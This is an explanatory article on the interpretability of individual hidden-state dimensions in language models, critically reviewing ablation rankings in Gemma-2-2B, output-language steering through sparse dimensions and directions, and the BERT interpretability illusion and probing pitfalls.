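Losses are heavily concentrated at the top of the damage ranking, and only the first 12 places have an average loss of at least 4 points. In abstract algebra, switching off the most damaging dimension lowers the model's score by 26 points, or 13 of the 50 questions, while switching off most dimensions makes almost no difference.

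### Choosing a dimension on the questions that score it

Each question is worth 2 points, so switching off the hundredth-ranked dimension loses the model about one correct answer per subject. That figure is less reliable than an average over 57 subjects suggests. Roh and colleagues ranked the 2,304 dimensions separately for each subject, using the same 50 questions that supply the score. With that many dimensions, switching some of them off will lose an answer or two by chance, and the ranking puts those dimensions near the top in every subject.

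At the other end of the ranking, 38 places show an average *gain* of 2 points or more. Removing a dimension might occasionally help a model, but much of this gain is probably noise that the sorting has collected in one place. The gains therefore give a rough idea of how many of the losses could also be noise. About 180 places show a loss of 2 points or more, so noise of the same size in both directions would not explain all the losses. Still, the ranking is poor evidence that any particular dimension around the hundredth place matters.

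The 14.56-point loss for first place has the same problem. It may not belong to any single dimension, because the worst dimension can differ from subject to subject. Unless one dimension is the worst in all 57 subjects, every dimension's average loss is smaller than 14.56 points.

The magnitude ranking avoids this problem because Roh and colleagues computed it from the identification questions and then measured the loss on the evaluation questions. Removing the top dimension in this ranking causes the 11.40-point loss. This figure is for Gemma-2-2B, since accuracy falls from the same 56.53 percent to 45.13. The top dimension is number 334 in all four subjects for which they discuss it (high school biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science). If the same is true of most other subjects, 11.40 points is close to the average effect of removing dimension 334.

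That loss amounts to about 325 of the 2,850 evaluation questions. If an edit only changed at random which questions the model gets right, the net change would have a standard deviation of at most 53 questions (the square root of 2,850), so chance cannot plausibly explain a loss this large. At rank 100 the loss is 0.60 points, or about 17 questions, which chance could easily produce. At rank 500 accuracy is 0.04 points higher than in the intact model.

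The difference between 14.56 and 11.40 points may not be due only to luck in the first ranking. The second figure would also be lower if the largest dimension is not the most important one in every subject. Choosing the worst dimension on 25 of the evaluation questions and measuring its loss on the other 25 would separate the two explanations.

### Finding critical dimensions by their size

Testing every dimension takes a great deal of computing, so Roh and colleagues looked for a shortcut. Write $m_j(l,n)$ for the average value of dimension $j$ over all the tokens of question $n$ at layer $l$. With $N$ questions and $L$ layers, their importance score is

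$$s_j = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n}\lvert m_j(l,n)\rvert,$$

so the sign is dropped only after the averaging over tokens. A dimension that sits at 50 on half of the tokens and at −50 on the other half scores zero, although zeroing it would be a large edit. The score therefore favours dimensions whose values stay on one side of zero, along with those that have an enormous value at a single token.

For each subject, the paper calls the 100 dimensions with the highest scores domain-critical. On average, these 100 include 89.39 percent of the ten dimensions whose removal did the most damage, compared with 4.3 percent for a random choice of 100. (The set of ten is sometimes smaller because it leaves out dimensions that tied for the last places.) The 100 dimensions include 94.91 percent of the top five and 78.88 percent of the top twenty.

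Size is therefore a good guide to which dimensions the model needs. Roh and colleagues take this as support for their view that large dimensions arise because parts of the model specialise in a subject. But the recall may reflect the size of the edit, as in any search by effect size. In high school biology, the top dimension scores 115.16, the tenth 10.97 and the hundredth 1.88, while the average over all dimensions is 1.17. Removing the top dimension therefore takes away about 100 times as much as removing an average one, whether or not either is related to biology.

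The overlap between subjects is also evidence against specialisation, at least for the largest dimensions. The top ten lists for high school biology and high school mathematics share eight dimensions, and 334, 1393, 1645 and 1068 rank first to fourth in both. Dimensions 2106 and 682 appear only in the biology list, and 987 and 1046 only in the mathematics list. If "domain-critical" means critical for only one domain, at most two of the ten dimensions in each list qualify in this comparison.

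### What counts as a wrong answer

Qwen's 21.97 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing a letter on four-option questions. The scoring may explain this. Roh and colleagues prompt the model to respond with a single character and count an answer as correct only if the generated text strictly matches the correct letter, so "The answer is B" is wrong even when B is right. They describe this scoring for a later experiment, but the sweep probably used it too, because Qwen's unedited accuracy is 73.30 percent in both.

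An edit that disrupts the format of the answers can thus look like a loss of knowledge. This could also be happening in Gemma. If 26 percent of its answers were in the wrong format and the rest were as accurate as before, its accuracy would fall from 56.5 to 42 percent, enough to explain the whole rank-1 loss. Some of the largest dimensions appear to respond to the format of the task. For example, dimension 1645, third in both lists, has its highest values on words such as "Answer", "questions" and "must".

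Chance could also produce a score below 25 percent, even if the formatting is intact. If a model guesses on 50 questions, its score has a standard deviation of about 6 points. If switching off either of two dimensions reduced Qwen to guessing, taking the lower of the two scores in each subject would give an average of about 21.5 percent. It would help to count how many of the edited model's answers are a single letter from A to D, and to compare its logits for those four letters directly, which removes the format from the measurement.

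An edit that reduces a model to guessing in every subject has disabled something that all the subjects depend on, so it does not reveal what the dimension was for. Gemma's loss is more interesting because the damaged model still scores well above the guessing level of 25 percent, which means it can read questions and answer many of them.

### The labels for dimensions 334, 1046 and 2106

To find out what individual dimensions respond to, Roh and colleagues averaged each dimension's value across layers at every token and looked at the tokens with the highest averages. They did this for single prompts and then for whole sets of questions, where they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sort each dimension's top 100 tokens into classes.

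| Dimension | Proposed meaning | Top tokens in biology questions | Top tokens in mathematics questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 334 | Subject and topic of the text | 84% biology | 53% mathematics, 43% general |
| 1046 | Numbers and symbols | 44% general | 34% numbers, 19% variables |
| 2106 | Biological vocabulary | 73% biology, 19% general | 54% general |

For dimension 334, the share of subject terms is 64 percent in chemistry and 44 percent in computer science.

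These percentages are hard to judge without a base rate. Biology questions contain many biology terms, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prefer the subject's own class whenever a token, even a word fragment, was relevant to it. If half of the tokens in biology questions would count as biology under those rules, 73 percent is a modest excess. Applying the same procedure to a few randomly chosen dimensions would provide that base rate.

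The contrast between the two subjects is also less informative than it seems. In mathematics, the top words for dimension 2106 are mostly general, and Roh and colleagues conclude that its biological focus vanishes there. But questions about triangles and probabilities contain hardly any biological words, so the top words would be mostly general even if the dimension still responded strongly to biology.

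Repeated words may further inflate the figures for dimension 334. Every biology prompt begins with the same sentence, which says the multiple-choice questions are "about high school biology". A token's value depends only on the token and the text before it, so "biology" in that sentence has the same value every time (147.3 in both of the prompts whose values are listed). If the researchers counted repeats, this one word could fill a large part of the list of 100. They note that in the chemistry questions, "chemistry" is the most frequent token at the highest values.

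Dimension 2106 has the most convincing label of the three. In a question about cellular respiration, its top tokens include "ATP", "respiration", "phosphorylation" and "NAD". In a question about lipids, they include "acids", "glycerol" and "fatty". Both prompts open with the same sentence, so the top tokens follow the content of the question. However, this evidence comes from only two questions, both about biochemistry.

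In a question about an equilateral triangle, dimension 1046 has its highest value, 0.4, on the digit 2. The next nine values are all negative, from −0.4 to −6.3, and several of those are also on digits. Yet it ranks eighth for mathematics by magnitude, the score used to select it, so it must be well below zero on most tokens. Numbers are where it comes closest to zero, not where its magnitude is largest. The score ignores sign, whereas the list of top tokens includes only the highest values, so a list of the lowest tokens might suggest quite a different name. The same goes for dimension 1393, which ranks second in both subjects and is negative on every token in the four published lists except the first.

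### What dimension 334 responds to

Dimension 334 has its highest value on the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that the tokeniser puts in front of the text. Its value there averages about 2,044 over the layers, whatever the question. It is 325.6 on "The", the first real word in every prompt, and 147.3 on "biology". *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports massive activations on this marker, far larger than at later positions, in the original Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 3B. The highest value of dimension 334 is therefore part of a pattern that several models share and that is unrelated to the subject of the text.

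Roh and colleagues excluded special tokens when classifying the top 100, which is reasonable if the aim is to study meaning. But their score includes the marker, and zeroing removes it too.

The dimension's other values don't distinguish the topic very sharply either. Its score in the biology questions is 115. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the marker contributes about 14 of that, so the other tokens must average roughly 100 (assuming the sign is the same in most layers). The value on "biology" is then less than 50 percent above that average. In the lipids question, the ten highest tokens include "school" at 131.3, "hydrophobic" at 123.7, "the" at 120.8 and a question mark at 116.0. "School" and "questions" are also among the highest tokens in the mathematics prompts, along with "probability", "integers" and "triangle".

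Dimension 334 is large nearly everywhere and somewhat larger on many content words. This pattern fits the proposal that the dimension marks the text's subject, but it would also fit a dimension that rises on informative nouns whatever the subject. One could test this by comparing the dimension's value on "mitochondria" in a biology question and in a mathematics question. The value should be lower in the mathematics question if the dimension tracks the topic of the whole text, and about the same in both if it only rises on informative nouns.

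### Why activity does not explain the effect of zeroing

Even if dimension 2106 is high on biological terms and low elsewhere, that shows only where the model writes to it, not whether later layers use the value or what they use it for. Zeroing the dimension shows that the model depends on something in it, but that may not be the part that varies with the subject.

The topic signal that gave dimension 334 its name is only a small part of what zeroing removes. Zeroing removes about 147 on the word "biology", of which about 100 is also present on ordinary tokens, and about 2,044 on the marker. Any of the other parts could be responsible for the 11.40 points. Zeroing can therefore be misleading, as in LLaMA2-7B, where removing massive values ruined the model but setting them to their averages did almost no harm.

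Two narrower edits on Gemma could settle the matter. The first would zero dimension 334 only on the marker. The second would leave the marker alone and set the dimension on every later token to its average over many texts, which keeps the constant and erases the topic signal. If accuracy stayed at about 56 percent after the second edit, the model would not need the topic signal to answer these questions, however clearly that signal shows up in a list of tokens.

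If the labels are right, removing dimension 2106 should lower accuracy more in biology and medicine than in law or history, and removing dimension 1046 should lower it most in mathematics and physics. The average losses by rank can't test this, because each rank combines different dimensions from different subjects. Roh and colleagues include a comparison across subjects, but it starts at the third-ranked dimension and so leaves out dimension 334, for which they report both the strongest effect and the most prominent label. Even a clear difference between biology and law should be interpreted with some care, because 50 questions per subject are few and accuracy can't fall much in a subject where the model is already guessing.

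### Steering with hundreds of dimensions

Roh and colleagues also tried to improve Gemma's answers with steering vectors. For each subject, they sorted the identification questions by whether the model answered correctly, averaged the states in each group, and used the difference between the averages at each layer as the steering vector. They added either the whole vector, which covers all 2,304 dimensions, or only its entries for the 100 to 500 dimensions with the highest magnitude scores.

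The selective method raised average MMLU accuracy by 3.09 points, while the full vector raised it by 1.51. The selective method was better in 34 of the 57 subjects, worse in 5 and tied in 18. In high school biology, it gained 6 points while the full vector gained none.

The comparison favours the selective method, however. For each subject, Roh and colleagues report the best result over all settings, chosen on the evaluation questions themselves. The full vector had ten possible strengths. The selective method had the same ten strengths with each of five set sizes, which makes 50 attempts. When they fixed the number of dimensions for all subjects, most of the advantage disappeared:

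| Dimensions steered | Average gain (points) | Subjects better / worse / tied against the full vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.47 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| 200 | 1.61 | 23 / 17 / 17 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19 / 12 / 26 |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18 / 14 / 25 |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21 / 11 / 25 |
| All 2,304 | 1.51 | – |

With 500 dimensions, the remaining advantage is 0.56 points, or about 16 questions in 2,850. The selective method also averaged 0.95 to 1.93 points higher in four other models, but again with 50 settings to the other method's ten.

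It is also unclear how much the choice of dimensions matters. Roh and colleagues did not steer randomly chosen dimensions on MMLU, so any 500 might have done about as well, or a weaker push might be safer than a full one. The smallest version of the edit changes 100 dimensions at once, so the 6-point gain in biology can't be credited to dimension 2106 or any other single dimension.

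## Changing the output language through a few hundred dimensions

Roh and colleagues raised Gemma's exam scores by about 3 points at best when they steered hundreds of dimensions at once. Editing a similar number of dimensions has a much clearer effect on the language a model writes in. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025) overwrote 400 "language-specific dimensions" at a single layer, and the model translated English sentences into French or Chinese without being told which language to use. This is good evidence that the 400 dimensions together can control the output language, but much weaker evidence about any single dimension.

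### Choosing dimensions from 50 sentences

The method came from an observation about Llama2-13B, which has 40 layers. Applying the output matrix to the state at layer 22, as if it were the last layer, already gives high scores to English words for the right content, even when the model later writes in another language. Between layer 22 and the last layer, most dimensions change little and a few change a lot. Zhong and colleagues guessed that those few turn an English-like state into one for the output language, such as Japanese.

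To find them for Japanese in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the procedure is:

1. Run 50 Japanese sentences through the model and average the state over the tokens of each sentence, once at layer 20 and once at the last layer.
2. Average over the 50 sentences, which leaves two numbers for each dimension $i$: $\mu_i^{\text{mid}}$ and $\mu_i^{\text{last}}$.
3. Rank the dimensions by $\lvert \mu_i^{\text{last}} - \mu_i^{\text{mid}} \rvert$ and keep the top $K$.

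This is the monolingual version. The parallel version uses 50 Japanese sentences with their English translations and ranks dimensions by the difference between the Japanese and English averages at the last layer.

Only the parallel version compares two languages. In the monolingual version, a dimension that grows between layer 20 and the last layer in every language, including English, would rank high for all of them. Dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, whose massive activations disappear near the end of the network, would probably top every list if the averages include the first token. Running the same procedure on English sentences would show how many of the 400 dimensions aren't specific to Japanese, but Zhong and colleagues don't report this test.

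Both versions rank dimensions by raw difference, which favours dimensions with large values. Suppose one dimension averages 5 higher in Japanese than in English, with a standard deviation of 20, and another averages 1 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first ranks higher, although its gap is a quarter of a standard deviation and the second's is two standard deviations.

### Overwriting the values and scoring the output

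At one chosen layer, the edit replaces each selected dimension with its average from the last layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_i \leftarrow \alpha\,\mu_i^{\text{last}} \quad \text{for the } K \text{ selected dimensions.}$$

The edit leaves all other dimensions unchanged. Because it sets the edited dimensions to the same values for every sentence, it also erases any information they held about the particular sentence.

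The model is prompted to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without being told which one, so the edit only has to determine the output language. Zhong and colleagues tested French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, with 100 test sentences per language from each of up to three datasets. They measured accuracy as the share of outputs that fastText, an automatic language classifier, assigned to the intended language with a score above 0.5. For outputs in the right language, they also computed BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then multiplied BLEU by accuracy to get a combined score.

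Multiplying BLEU by the share of outputs in the target language matters because BLEU alone doesn't account for outputs in the wrong language. On Llama2-13B, one competing method produced German only 14.7 percent of the time, with a BLEU of 23.5 when it did, for a product of 3.5. The monolingual edit produced German 99.2 percent of the time with a BLEU of 17.5, for a product of 17.4.

### How many dimensions the switch needs

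Zhong and colleagues varied $K$, the number of overwritten dimensions, on Llama2-7B, using the parallel version at layer 20 with $\alpha = 0.4$. Overwriting more dimensions raised accuracy but lowered BLEU, as one would expect if each overwrite also removes some information about the sentence. The product of accuracy and BLEU was 13.62 with 50 dimensions, 14.91 with 100 and 15.80 with 400. So 50 dimensions, 1.2 percent of the model's 4,096, reach 86 percent of the score for 400. The next 50 add 8 percentage points, and the last 300 add 6.

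Changing the output language by editing 400 dimensions doesn't show that language is concentrated in them. If the entries of a direction are random draws from a normal distribution, the largest 400 of 4,096 hold about 43 percent of its squared length. Pushing on those 400 alone, a little more than twice as hard, would move the state as far along the direction as pushing on all 4,096. The result for 50 dimensions is stronger evidence of concentration, because the largest 50 entries of a random direction hold only about 10 percent. But the edit could be strong enough to make up for much of that shortfall. The values come from the last layer, where states are larger, and Zhong and colleagues don't say how large the edit is relative to the state it changes.

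Changing other behaviours takes a similar number of dimensions. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied learned directions that control whether a model declines a request. They could set 85 to 96 percent of a direction's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. By comparison, the 100- and 400-dimension edits in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* leave 98 and 90 percent of the state's dimensions unchanged. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) likewise reports that a few entries account for a large share of such a direction's squared length, and that a similar number of its smallest entries has no comparable effect. The comparison with the smallest entries is a weak control, since an edit built from near-zero entries hardly changes the state.

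### Results by model

All the main experiments used 400 dimensions. For comparison, the table includes two methods that edit neurons instead. Kojima and colleagues (2024) pick neurons whose activity predicts the language and replace their values, while Tang and colleagues (2024) pick neurons that are active in few languages and switch them on or off.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | BLEU | Product |
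| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | Neurons (Kojima) | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.76 |
| | Neurons (Tang) | 72.3 | 20.9 | 15.14 |
| | Dimensions, monolingual | 91.1 | 18.3 | 16.63 |
| | Dimensions, parallel | 92.6 | 17.9 | 16.57 |
| Llama2-13B | Neurons (Kojima) | 47.4 | 9.9 | 4.71 |
| | Neurons (Tang) | 53.9 | 21.4 | 11.53 |
| | Dimensions, monolingual | 96.9 | 16.7 | 16.14 |
| | Dimensions, parallel | 96.3 | 18.1 | 17.40 |
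| Llama3.1-8B | Dimensions, monolingual | 93.9 | 20.7 | 19.47 |
| | Dimensions, parallel | 76.8 | 10.0 | 7.70 |
| Aya23-8B | Dimensions, monolingual | 55.6 | 16.5 | 9.34 |
| | Dimensions, parallel | 61.7 | 17.3 | 10.69 |

On Llama2-13B, the dimension edits clearly beat both neuron methods. Their lead over Tang's method on Llama2-7B is much less secure. Tang's method scores higher in French, Chinese and Spanish when accuracy is multiplied by BLEU separately for each language, and its translations have a higher average BLEU. It loses overall mainly because it produced Japanese only 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for the dimension edits.

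The comparison was also uneven. Zhong and colleagues ran the neuron methods with their published settings, but for their own method they searched over layers and strengths and reported the best setting for each model. They don't mention using separate sentences for this search, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

The results depend a good deal on the layer and strength of the edit. The best layer was 19 for both Llama2 models, with a strength of 0.3 or 0.4, while the monolingual version on Aya23-8B needed layer 29 and a strength of 1.2. Later layers generally need a stronger edit because the state grows with depth. In one example at layer 27, Llama2-7B dropped a clause about higher prices from a Chinese translation at a strength of 0.5, translated the sentence well at 0.7, and rendered "chain store" too literally at 0.9. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes a similar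 difficulty in choosing a layer. Steering lacks specificity where most of the structure is common to all languages, and the model often can't recover the quality of its text where language-specific signals dominate.

For most middle layers of Llama2-7B, there is an edit strength at which the model writes in the target language more than 60 percent of the time. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimensions keep their role from layer to layer. But an edit at layer 15 may work only because part of it survives in the residual stream until the last layer, where it raises the scores of Chinese tokens, much as Pythia's outliers do for "the". BLEU tends to be higher for edits at earlier layers, however, which suggests that the later layers use the new values.

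### A reliable core and an unreliable fringe

The two ways of choosing dimensions should agree if both find the ones that control language. On Llama2-7B, they agree on 77.6 percent of the top 50 dimensions (about 39) but only 44.6 percent of the top 400 (about 178). Excluding those 39, the two lists of 400 share only about 140 of their remaining 361 dimensions. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39 in total (400 × 400 / 4,096), so the overlap is far above chance even in the lower part of the lists. But whether a dimension in that part counts as "language-specific" depends largely on the procedure used.

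The core of about 39 dimensions is more trustworthy. However, both procedures use the same last-layer average for the target language and rank dimensions by raw size, so they would tend to select the same very large dimensions regardless of what those dimensions do.

The lists for different languages also overlap. In the monolingual version on Llama2-7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400 dimensions, about five times the number expected by chance. The three European languages share 140 to 152 with one another. Pairs that mix a European language with Chinese or Japanese share 88 to 118, still more than twice the chance level. Such overlap across all pairs is expected if the procedure also selects dimensions that change with depth in any language. Those dimensions alone can't explain the extra overlap among the European languages and between Chinese and Japanese, so some of the selected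 dimensions respond to the language, or perhaps to its script.

"Language-specific" is therefore a misleading name for many of these dimensions. Nearly half of the dimensions changed to make the model write Chinese are also changed to make it write Japanese. The two edits must differ in the remaining dimensions or in the values they give the shared ones.

Zhong and colleagues did not test any dimension alone. The smallest set they report a score for has 50 dimensions, and they did not overwrite randomly chosen dimensions as a control. The switch might depend on five of the 50 or need small contributions from all of them.

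### Moving the state along one language axis

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tried to switch the output language by moving the model's state along a single direction, which can involve every dimension. He generated about 1.26 million outputs with two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers), each with 2,048 dimensions.

For each layer and language pair, he collected states from 20,000 pairs of sentences in United Nations documents and subtracted their average $\mu$. He then ran a principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the states vary along them, and kept the first 150. The language axis $d$ is the direction that best separates the two languages, measured by the gap between their averages divided by the spread within each language. Unlike in the ranking of raw differences, a direction doesn't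 score higher just because its values are large.

The axis gives each state one language coordinate, $z = (h - \mu)\cdot d$. If $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, the steering edit and the ablation are

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\Delta\, d \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \leftarrow h - z\,d.$$

So a strength of 1 moves the state by the typical distance from English to Chinese. The ablation sets the coordinate to its average over both languages and leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged.

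As a control, Srivastav moved the state equally far in random directions. Without steering, Qwen answered English prompts with no Chinese characters. At layer 18 and a strength of 5, the language axis raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4 percent, while random directions raised it to 2.7 percent. Chinese prompts gave 89.0 percent Chinese characters without steering, 0.1 percent after a push towards English and 86.6 percent after a random push. The size of the push therefore doesn't explain the switch in Qwen. The evidence is weaker for Llama's late layers, where random pushes also changed the language to some extent. A stricter control would push along another of the 150 components, because real states vary a good deal along those and very little along most random directions.

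The layers at which steering works depend on the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch:

| Switch | Qwen 3.5-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Chinese | 17–23, with marked resistance at 12 | 4–6 and 11–16 |
| Chinese to English | smooth across the middle layers | middle and later layers |
| English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 | 4–10 and 14–16 |
| Spanish to English | 12–17 | a narrower range than the reverse |

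In both models, edits at the last layer tend to make the text become repetitive. In Qwen's better range, the edit vector is only about 10 to 40 percent as long as the hidden state vector.

Ablation had a much weaker effect. Removing the language coordinate in Qwen's early or middle layers left the output for Chinese prompts at 89.0 percent Chinese characters. The share fell only when the coordinate was removed at layer 24, the last layer, where it dropped to 17.6 percent and the text shifted towards English. In Llama, removal at the last layer lowered the share from 93.4 to 26 percent. Spanish was even harder to suppress. The axis is enough to switch the language, but it isn't necessary at most layers, apparently because later blocks can restore the language from information elsewhere in the state. Srivastav concludes that language is a "messier" feature than some others, partly redundant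 and spread over several directions.

His measures also don't test whether the meaning survives. Given a Chinese prompt about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, unsteered Qwen confirmed in Chinese that Dylan had won in 2016. When steered towards English at layer 18, it wrote that he had never received the prize. Srivastav describes the steered text as preserving meaning, but the share of Chinese characters in a text can't show this. The BLEU scores of Zhong and colleagues are better evidence on this point.

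### Dimensions and directions on the same task

The two experiments used different models, prompts and measures, so their scores are not comparable. *LangFIR* (Wong, Siddique and Sajjad, 2026) compared both kinds of edit on one task, using the same translation prompt that does not name the language. It covered twelve target languages and used separate sentences for building, tuning and testing the edits. The table gives accuracy multiplied by BLEU.

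| What they added to the state | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Selected dimensions, monolingual | 3.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Selected dimensions, parallel | 9.5 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Difference between language averages, all dimensions | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |

Taking the difference between two averages over all dimensions is about as simple as choosing 400 of them, and it scores far higher. However, Wong and colleagues did not repeat the original method exactly. They describe every method as adding a vector of standard length to the state, so they apparently did not overwrite the selected dimensions. This may help explain why the monolingual dimensions average about 9 in their paper and 21 in the original, on the four languages that both tested on Llama 3.1 8B. A direction can also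 score lower than the selected dimensions. One that Wong and colleagues derived by principal component analysis, without parallel sentences, scored 1.6 to 3.3, which was lower on every model.

The last row of the table covers work with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Wong and colleagues kept the dictionary entries, called features, that were active on all their sentences in a language but not on random strings of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five usually remained per language at the layer they analysed, and steering with just one worked well. Removing a language's top two features raised the model's prediction error on text in that language and hardly affected other languages, but removing the English features had almost no effect. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders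 Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or roughly two per language per layer across 15 languages and 16 layers. They steered with several features at a time, across several layers, because the features tend to be active together.

So the same behaviour can be described with 50 to 400 dimensions or with between one and a handful of directions. The second description is shorter, but a direction in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 weights, and Srivastav had to fit a new axis for every layer and language pair. A list of dimension numbers is easier to find and to reuse at another layer. But the list alone doesn't determine the output language, which depends on the values written into the dimensions, and a set of values across many dimensions is a direction, or part of one.

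If the model uses a direction, the 400 dimensions may just be the ones where that direction has its largest entries. That would explain the small difference between 100 and 400, and also the disagreement over the lower ranks, where many entries are similar in size. It would also mean that a dimension such as 1,000 could be on the lists for both Chinese and Japanese without representing either language. Showing that a single dimension is responsible for more than a share of the effect would require overwriting it alone, and also overwriting the other 49 without it.

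## Whether one dimension keeps its meaning across prompts and datasets

People who name a dimension usually work from one set of texts. Roh and colleagues, for example, named dimensions 1046 and 2106 of Gemma-2-2B after looking at their top tokens in exam questions. A 2021 study of BERT showed that a name found this way may not fit other texts. The effect of an edit can be just as inconsistent, since adding the same vector to the state may raise a model's preference for an answer on one prompt and lower it on the next.

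### One dimension of BERT with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) were the first to state the problem clearly, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT-base: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence they kept the last-layer state at the marker that opens every input, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. They call the 768 dimensions of this state "neurons".

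The ten sentences with the highest values on dimension 221 had a different theme in each corpus. The Quora questions asked what particular songs mean, including songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The Wikipedia sentences opened with a date, such as the day Everton's talks about a new stadium became public. In the sentences from novels, someone took an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one of these lists, read alone, would have supported a confident name for the dimension.

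To see how common this is, six annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Two annotators read each list.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest values on a dimension | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
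| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns are therefore mostly real properties of the sentences, but they change with the corpus. The average dimension showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. That average must come from fairly few dimensions, since there were only 25 lists in all.

The second row of the table shows that random directions gave readable patterns as often as single dimensions did, so a clear theme in a dimension's top ten is not evidence that the dimension is special. This is what we would expect from the rotation argument.

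### Why each corpus produces a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of the data:

1. Each corpus occupies its own region of the 768-dimensional space. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from.
2. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together.
3. The ten sentences furthest along any direction come from the edge of the region, where neighbours tend to resemble each other. Another corpus has a different edge, and so a different theme.

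They tested this account by checking whether the top sentences lie about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two sets of distances was larger for lists with a pattern (0.026) than for lists without one (0.010). This supports the explanation, but both overlaps are small, so I would not conclude that closeness accounts for most of the patterns.

The most unusual 1 percent of the Quora questions also fill 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 dimensions. But leaving out the most unusual 1 percent, or even 10 percent, did not remove the illusion.

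Some dimensions follow the same trend in all four corpora tested. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each corpus into five equal groups by a dimension's value and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. In a single corpus, the count rose or fell at every step for 23 to 30 percent of dimension–word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only about 1.6 percent of pairs rose in all four corpora or fell in all four. That figure would be about 0.06 percent if the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, so some trends are general, but far fewer than any one corpus suggests. The words that most often show a steady trend in all four corpora are quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was".

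These results come from one summary state in an encoder, and the numbers may differ in a next-word model such as Gemma. But the method of reading top examples is the same in both, and so is the remedy of reading them in several unrelated corpora.

### When a ranking reflects the classifier

Another way to find meaningful dimensions is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of a word from the model's state, and then rank the dimensions by how much they help. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined this practice in a multilingual version of BERT. (They also write "neuron" for one of the 768 dimensions.) They compared three rankings for properties such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages and at three layers:

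- The linear ranking trains a linear classifier and orders dimensions by the size of its weights.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that each dimension follows a normal distribution and repeatedly adds the dimension that most improves the classifier.
- The probeless ranking trains nothing. It orders dimensions by the difference between their average values for, say, past-tense and present-tense words, much as Zhong and colleagues compared Japanese with English.

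Researchers had usually judged a ranking by how well its own classifier did with the top few dimensions, so a good score could come from a good classifier even if the ranking was poor. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two effects by testing every ranking, along with reversed and random rankings, with both classifiers. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best dimensions.

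The Gaussian classifier often scored higher by memorising which words carry which label. Antverg and Belinkov found this by giving words random labels. A probe that also predicts those labels well has memorised the words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about tense or gender. In some cases, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian classifier's ranking of dimensions than with its own, at least for small sets of dimensions.

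### Information the model holds but does not use

Even a good ranking shows only which dimensions a probe can read a property from. The model may not use that information, so Antverg and Belinkov edited the top-ranked dimensions and looked at the words the model then predicted.

In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at the later layers, did not change the output. When it did, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation.

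Their other edit pushes each selected dimension from the average for one value of the property towards the average for another:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,(\mu_i^{\text{new}} - \mu_i^{\text{old}}).$$

The multiplier $\alpha_i$ is 8 for the top-ranked dimension and falls to 0 for the last one in the set. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same word in another form, such as "made" for "makes". With 50 dimensions from the probeless ranking, pushing changed only the gender of a Spanish word in 37 percent of cases, while zeroing the same 50 never did. The table gives the success rate where adding more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

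| Property and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
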